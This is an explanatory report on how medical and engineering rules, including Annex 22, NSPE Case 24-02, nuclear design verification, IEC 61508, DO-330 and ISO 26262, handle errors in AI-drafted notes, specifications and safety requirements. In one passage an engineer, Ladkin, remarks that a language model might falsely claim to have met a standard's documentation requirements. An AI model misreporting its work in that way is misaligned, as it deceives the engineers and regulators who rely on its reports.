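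| FDA's credibility framework | Draft as of March 2026 | Company proposes them according to risk | Depends on the context of use | Company maintains credibility over the model's life |
| US manufacturing rule, 21 CFR 211.22(c) | Binding | No figure for AI | Quality unit clears every output | Other manufacturing rules apply |
| Annex 22 | Draft | Independent test data; at least as good as the process replaced | Qualified staff answer for language-model output | Regular checks, and a decision on retesting after each change |
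| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, but not yet applicable | Maker tests the system and declares its accuracy | A person must be able to oversee and override it | Maker monitors use and reports serious incidents |

None of these rules sets a maximum share of wrong drug names. Annex 22 comes closest by requiring a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. That requirement is sensible for AI scribes too, because doctors' own notes also contain unsupported statements, as Asgari and colleagues found. But a hospital can apply it only if it has measured the errors in its old notes, and few hospitals will have done so before buying a scribe.

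The draft also requires enough test data for statistical confidence in every relevant subgroup. By the same calculation as for Ontario's two consultations, an evaluator needs 299 consecutive names without an error to show that a scribe gets fewer than 1% of drug names wrong. If combination products and rarely used drugs count as separate subgroups, each needs its own 299 error-free names. Although the draft bars language models from critical work, a hospital could still apply its test requirements, which are the most demanding in the table.

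### If the reviewer misses the error

Nearly all of these rules require a person to approve the draft as the last step. Henry Li, the Alberta emergency physician, told Glauser that regulators and licensing bodies clearly require the physician to verify the note. This makes the physician responsible for errors, but a rule that relies only on reviewers like those in the planted-error experiment will let most errors through.

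Participants in the MHRA workshop agreed that even experienced reviewers may miss hallucinations, and that checking for them takes a lot of effort. They wanted automated checks as well as human ones. They also wanted an acceptable hallucination rate to be set before a product is approved and monitored afterwards, but did not propose a figure. Some proposed placing clinical documentation in a "caution zone", where staff use AI only under close supervision.

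The workshop also looked at AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which is designed to leave fewer errors for the reviewer to catch. It answers doctors' questions from a controlled collection of UK clinical guidelines and drug information, cites its sources, and withholds an answer if it finds nothing relevant. In 333 tests it produced no major hallucinations, while a general GPT model produced six in 80. SmartGuideline's true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

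In 35 tests (10.5%), SmartGuideline reported that it couldn't answer although the information was in its collection. The GPT model never did this. A doctor can see that an answer is missing and look it up, but would be much less likely to notice if a scribe dropped a doubtful drug name from a note without leaving a gap.

The draft of Annex 22 best answers the objection because it treats the reviewer as part of the system that needs testing. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person checks its output, it should monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any other manual process. It should also keep records of the reviews and, for critical work, may have to check every output. A hospital could monitor its doctors in a similar way by planting a few wrong drug names in practice drafts each month and counting how many they find. This would use some of the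 time the scribe saves.

The EMA has gone further, asking experts whether human oversight is sufficient even with technical safeguards, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two would be enough. It therefore does not appear to be confident in human review.

NHS England lists overreliance on scribes as a risk that hospitals have to reduce, and it wants them to monitor accuracy with data collected independently of the manufacturer. These audits have to be fairly large. If 1% of signed notes name a wrong drug, an audit of 20 notes has an 82% chance of finding none, while an audit of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditors also need the recordings, because a note can seem correct even when it names the wrong drug. NHS England therefore suggests that hospitals ask suppliers how long they keep audio and transcripts. If the supplier deletes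 the audio after a week, as the Amsterdam cardiology department's system does, the hospital has to draw and check its sample within that week.

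## What engineering rules require before a draft is used

NHS rules divide responsibility for an AI-drafted note among the supplier, the hospital and the doctor. In American engineering, one licensed engineer usually takes responsibility for a whole document by sealing it. This duty is older than language models and applies no matter who or what wrote the first draft. Where a mistake could kill people, other rules add a check by someone who did not prepare the design, and some also require evidence about the software the engineers used.

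### What a seal attests

US states license professional engineers and can revoke their licences. An engineer who seals a specification declares that they had responsible charge of it, meaning direct control and personal supervision of the work. This is a stronger declaration than a doctor's attestation, which confirms only that the doctor reviewed the note. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion from the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, defines responsible charge as requiring the engineer to be "actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Reviewing a finished document without having taken part in the design is not enough.

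State boards have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2024) treats AI like any other software. Engineers may use it if they check that its output is complete and accurate, and they remain responsible for whatever they seal. They should not use it on projects they lack the education or experience for. That condition matters because recognising a misapplied standard, like the one in the insulation specification, takes knowledge of the subject.

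### The NSPE opinion on AI drafts

*PE Matters* (2025) lists NSPE's opinion, Case 24-02, among the society's newly available cases. The case concerns an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", who had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and design changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A gave the client's information to an AI program to draft the report, and used an AI drafting tool that was new to the market for the plans and technical specifications.

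Engineer A reviewed the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases. The client found it satisfactory, although it read as if two people had written it. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments for the site. The client noticed that the plans had misaligned dimensions and left out key safety features that local regulations required.

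The board reached three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had verified the text, but had not asked the client's permission to share private information and had not documented the technical citations that the report needed.
2. Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but Engineer A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output.
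3. Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it. The board still advises engineers to consider telling clients when AI plays a significant role.

This client caught the missing safety features, but the next one may not know the local regulations.

The opinion is less clear about how much involvement responsible charge requires. Under NSPE's definition, an engineer can't acquire it just by reviewing a finished document, yet the board accepted that Engineer A had directed and controlled the report, largely because the review was thorough. The board may have given weight to Engineer A's other work, such as observing the site for over a year and refining the prompts. But Engineer A had also supplied the information for the plans, so the board seems to have based its decision on the depth of the review.

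The board's reasoning on confidentiality is also questionable, because it treats uploading information to an "open-source" AI interface as much the same as making it public. An engineer can run open-source software on an office computer without sending the client's data to anyone, while a closed commercial service may store it. Confidentiality depends on where the data goes, as the Texas board recognises when it tells engineers to find out how a program uses and stores what they enter.

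### A verification record for architects

Architects have a similar duty, which licensing laws often call responsible control. Years later, an insurer or a court may ask who checked a particular citation, and the firm may need to show that it met this duty. Legal 500's article *Reasonable Control* (12 November 2026) proposes that architects record their checks of AI-assisted work as they make them.

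The article gives a hypothetical example of how an invented clause could get into a sealed document. A model drafts a study of the building code and cites a provision on the fire resistance of the structural frame. The provision doesn't exist in the edition that applies to the project, because the model has combined the code with another jurisdiction's amendment. Nobody is assigned to trace the citation, so the architect reads the conclusion but not the provision and seals the documents.

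A record under this proposal covers the AI's contribution, the test, the source, the person who made the check and the result. For the fire-resistance study, it might show that a model drafted the paragraph and that a named architect searched for the provision in the adopted code and its local amendments, did not find it, and replaced it. This is more useful than a general statement that somebody reviewed the draft, because completing the record requires opening the code.

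The method is only a proposal. According to Legal 500, guidance from the American Institute of Architects (AIA), the positions of two regulatory bodies and the NSPE opinion don't together establish a single binding method for architects. Adopting the method does not prove that a firm met its legal duties. A firm without a record may still have checked, but it would have to rely on its staff's memories to show that.

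### A second person's check

AIA's *Quality control* (2025) recommends that a qualified member of staff who did not help to prepare the drawings and specifications check them once they are complete. In American nuclear plants, the law requires an independent check for the parts that matter to safety. The rule is Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, usually written "10 CFR 50, Appendix B", and it has 18 criteria for quality assurance.

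Criterion III, which covers design, requires the organisation to carry design requirements over correctly into specifications and drawings, and to include suitable quality standards in these documents. Someone other than the original designer must then verify the design, though they may work for the same organisation. They can review the design, repeat the calculation by a different or simpler method, or have a prototype tested under the most adverse conditions.

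Suppose an engineer designs a steel support for a cooling-water pipe and bases the calculation on high-strength bolts that can withstand 120,000 pounds per square inch. The right standard for these bolts is ASTM F3125. A language model drafts the purchase specification and cites ASTM A307, a real standard for ordinary carbon-steel bolts that are about half as strong.

Whether the verifier catches the error depends on the method. A verifier who repeats the calculation with the same 120,000 figure will confirm that the support is strong enough and may never look at the specification. A design review that compares each cited standard with the calculation will find the mismatch. A prototype test would reveal it only if the prototype has bolts bought to the faulty specification. Any repeated calculation for an AI draft should therefore be accompanied by a review of the citations.

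An error that the verifier misses may look more trustworthy after later checks. The purchasing department orders A307 bolts. An inspector compares the delivery with the order and correctly accepts it, because the bolts are genuine A307s. Both have done their jobs, but the plant now has complete records for bolts that are too weak.

Correcting the specification after its release counts as a design change, so it needs controls as strict as those for the original design. If the error is a significant threat to quality, Criterion XVI also requires the plant to find the cause and keep it from happening again. For an AI draft, that would presumably mean checking the other specifications that the same model wrote. This is an advantage over an ordinary office, where a reviewer can correct a wrong standard without telling anyone.

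How independent the checker must be can also depend on the risk. In Britain, BS 5975, the standard for temporary works such as scaffolding, lets a colleague check a simple design but requires another organisation to check a complex or unusual one. An outside checker is less likely to share the designer's assumptions. But if both firms ask the same language model which standard applies, they may get the same wrong answer.

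### Evidence about the tool

Some safety standards also require tool qualification, which is evidence that engineers can rely on a software tool for a stated use. These standards mainly concern software and electronics, where a faulty tool can put the same error into every product.

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. Its 2010 edition divides tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the final program. A T2 tool, such as test software, can fail to reveal a fault but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the program, so it can introduce a fault and must meet the strictest requirements.

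A model that writes code is clearly T3. A model that drafts requirements is harder to classify, because the standard lists requirements tools that don't generate code as an example of T1. But those tools store and organise what an engineer writes. If a model composes a false requirement, programmers may implement it as written, so it would be safer to treat the model as T3.

In aviation, the software standard DO-178C relies on a companion document, DO-330, for tool qualification. Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* describes DO-330's five levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The level depends on the harm the aircraft software could cause and on whether the tool could introduce an error or only miss one. A tool needs qualification when engineers use it to replace or reduce a required activity without verifying its output. If they fully verify the output, they can use the tool without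 qualifying it.

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that searches software for faults, lists what DO-330 would require before engineers could rely on the tool's results. Its developers would need a document describing what the tool does and the limits of its coverage, a plan for verifying it, and a process for reporting and resolving anomalies. They would also have to make sure everyone on the project uses the qualified version. Each release that changes the tool's abilities might need a new qualification.

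Qualifying a language model would be a severe burden. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that qualification is slow and expensive, and that each new version needs it again. A company could keep using one fixed version, but only if the developer continued to offer it, and a more accurate version would probably be on sale by the time qualification was finished.

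### A model that drafts safety requirements

ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, has the clearest method for deciding how much evidence a tool needs. Engineers combine two ratings to get a tool confidence level (TCL), as Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* explains. Tool impact (TI) is TI1 if an error in the tool can't introduce a fault into the product or leave one undetected, and TI2 if it can. Tool error detection (TD) is how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch such an error.

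| | TD1: high chance of detection | TD2: medium | TD3: low or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: the tool can't affect safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: the tool can affect safety | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* states that a tool needs formal qualification at TCL2 and TCL3 but not at TCL1. The name is confusing because a higher number means engineers need more evidence. It also leads some sellers to advertise that a tool has "achieved" a certain TCL, which Siemens calls misleading because the level describes how a particular project uses the tool.

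Suppose a carmaker has a language model draft the safety requirements for electric power steering from the company's hazard analysis. The model can leave out a requirement or get a number wrong, so it is TI2. Whether it needs qualification therefore depends on how its draft is checked. The table compares two made-up processes.

| Possible error in the draft | Weak checks: one engineer reads the draft | Strong checks |
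|---|---|---|
| No requirement for one of the hazards | The engineer has to notice something that isn't there | Software lists every hazard that has no requirement linked to it, and an engineer confirms that each link makes sense |
| Unwanted steering must stop within 200 milliseconds, when the limit should be 20 | The sentence reads well and the figure looks plausible | A second engineer works out each limit without seeing the draft, and a test creates the fault in a vehicle |
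| A requirement cites a clause that does not exist or covers something else | The engineer may trust the number | A reviewer opens every cited clause and compares it with the requirement |
| Result | TD3, so TCL3: the model needs qualification | TD1, so TCL1: no formal qualification |

The team has to judge detection separately for each kind of error. The software that looks for hazards without requirements would pass the 200-millisecond limit, because the hazard has a linked requirement. Without the second engineer and the vehicle test, the company could not justify TD1, however well it caught the other errors. ISO 26262 gives no percentages for high, medium and low, so the team also has to defend its choice of level to whoever assesses the project. Results such as those of the doctors who missed two thirds of faulty drafts make it hard to argue that one careful reader is enough for TD1.

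With the weak checks, the company would have to qualify the model, and ISO 26262 offers four methods. The company can rely on experience from past use, evaluate how the developer made the model, test the model, or show that the developer followed a safety standard. How strongly ISO 26262 recommends each method depends on how dangerous a failure would be. For the most dangerous failures, which probably include unwanted steering, it favours testing or development to a safety standard.

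None of these methods suits a general-purpose language model well. Past experience counts for less after an update, and a carmaker can't usually inspect how the developer trained the model. Developers of such models don't generally follow a vehicle safety standard. Testing is possible, but a team would need 2,995 correct requirements in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 contains an error, and it would have to start again after an update. Checking each draft rigorously is therefore more practical than qualifying the model, though it uses up much of the time the model saves.

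In *Using AI Agents in Contract-Based Design*, Slotosch argues that engineers can already assess AI development tools this way under ISO 26262's existing rules. In *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, Slotosch (2025) goes further, describing a process in which AI does much of the design, coding and review, conventional software checks the results, and people rarely intervene. He calls the concept mainly theoretical, and his company, Validas, has a commercial interest in tool qualification. The concept also seems better suited to code than to requirements, because software can check whether tests have run every line of a program but not whether 20 milliseconds is the right limit.

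### How a draft affects the person checking it

This approach assumes that the checks work equally well whatever the reviewer has read first. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, disputes this for safety analysis. He argues that tool qualification checks whether a tool works correctly but neglects its effect on the engineer, who may stop looking for hazards that the AI draft doesn't mention.

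Siddique describes four causes. The draft shapes what seems relevant to engineers, so they find it harder to think of other kinds of hazard. They spend their time checking what the draft contains instead of looking for what it omits. They also doubt their own findings when the AI has not reported the same ones. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the analysis. Siddique expects these effects to multiply, since each one reduces the ability that remains after the others.

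Suppose an engineer working alone finds 80% of the hazards and a model finds 50%. If they work separately and their misses are independent, together they find 90%. If the engineer reads the model's draft first and each of the four effects reduces their chance of finding a missed hazard by a sixth, that chance falls from 80% to about 39%. The two then find about 69% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would have found alone:

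0.5 + 0.5 × 0.39 ≈ 0.69

These figures are invented, and Siddique's theory also lacks direct measurements. For example, his figure of 60% to 70% of effort going into verification is his own estimate. The best evidence he cites is a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. The consultants were not safety engineers, but the result shows that people can do worse with a draft than without one.

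The drafts also need a lot of correction. In one study that Siddique cites, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. In another, four leading models wrote scenarios for a standard method of hazard analysis, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense. Newer models may well do better.

Siddique's advice doesn't depend on the exact figures. Engineers can analyse the hazards first and ask the model what they missed, or they can work separately from the model and have a lead analyst combine the results. They can also limit the model to formatting and cross-referencing. For the same reason, the second engineer in the steering example works out the time limits without seeing the draft.

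### Ladkin and Chambers on safety-critical code

The system-safety engineers who debated in July 2025 whether to compare several models also argued about code. Chambers wrote of the "inexorable replacement" of conventional code by language models in safety-critical systems. As evidence, he cited a talk in which Andrej Karpathy, formerly of Tesla, described neural networks gradually taking over jobs from conventional code, such as combining the images from a car's cameras. Chambers asked how engineers could protect the public when their methods, developed over 50 years, assume conventional code.

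Peter Bernard Ladkin, of the engineering company Causalis, called the word "inexorable" completely misplaced. He said that standards govern safety-critical code in most industries he knows, and that code written by a language model can't satisfy DO-178C, ISO 26262 or IEC 61508. The software part of IEC 61508 alone has more than 50 documentation requirements. A model might hallucinate that it had met them all, he wrote, but no person would take the claim seriously. He added that nobody he knew working on the standard's next edition saw how a deep neural network could meet the software part.

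Chambers's example and Ladkin's answer are partly about different things. The Tesla network runs inside the car in place of code, while a language model that helps a programmer writes ordinary code, which people can read and test before it goes into a product. Ladkin's objection is convincing if a company submits model-written code with the model's own assurance that it complies. It is less convincing if engineers use the model for a first draft, then review and test the code and produce the required documents themselves, which he does not show to be impossible.

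Chambers may still be right that use will spread. *Culture Clashes* (2026) describes growing interest in using language models for almost every task in safety-critical engineering, and warns that they remain prone to errors. But wide use wouldn't make the standards irrelevant. Ladkin noted that vehicles need official approval, and Ellims added that legally binding United Nations rules on brakes require manufacturers to give the authorities access to documents similar to those in ISO 26262. A carmaker that ignored the voluntary standard would still need much of the same evidence.

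### New standards still in draft

The main international effort to cover AI in safety work is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in several parts. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for the first part from the German standards body DIN, lists a scope that includes AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions as well as AI that runs inside them, so it could apply to a model that drafts requirements. The technical report that preceded it, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), included design and development in its scope but did not list verification.

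Siddique writes that an annex to the first part covers qualifying AI tools but doesn't account for how AI output affects the engineer's thinking. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, described the group's direction before a meeting in Sydney that October. He wanted AI developers to adopt safety engineering habits such as managing requirements, controlling versions and proving that a concept is valid, instead of celebrating when a system behaves well on some data.

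The specification does not appear to be final. The ISO/IEC comment period on the committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), which announces a webinar on 30 June, still warns that the content may change.

Other rules are also being revised. According to Analog Devices' *Desirable properties of software*, the new edition of IEC 61508 is expected in late 2026 or early 2027. For vehicles, a July 2026 proposal in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from UNECE, the United Nations body that sets vehicle regulations, would clarify which uses of AI in regulated safety systems a draft reference document covers. For now, a team that wants a language model to draft safety requirements has to classify the model under the existing tool rules, which were written with compilers and test software in mind.
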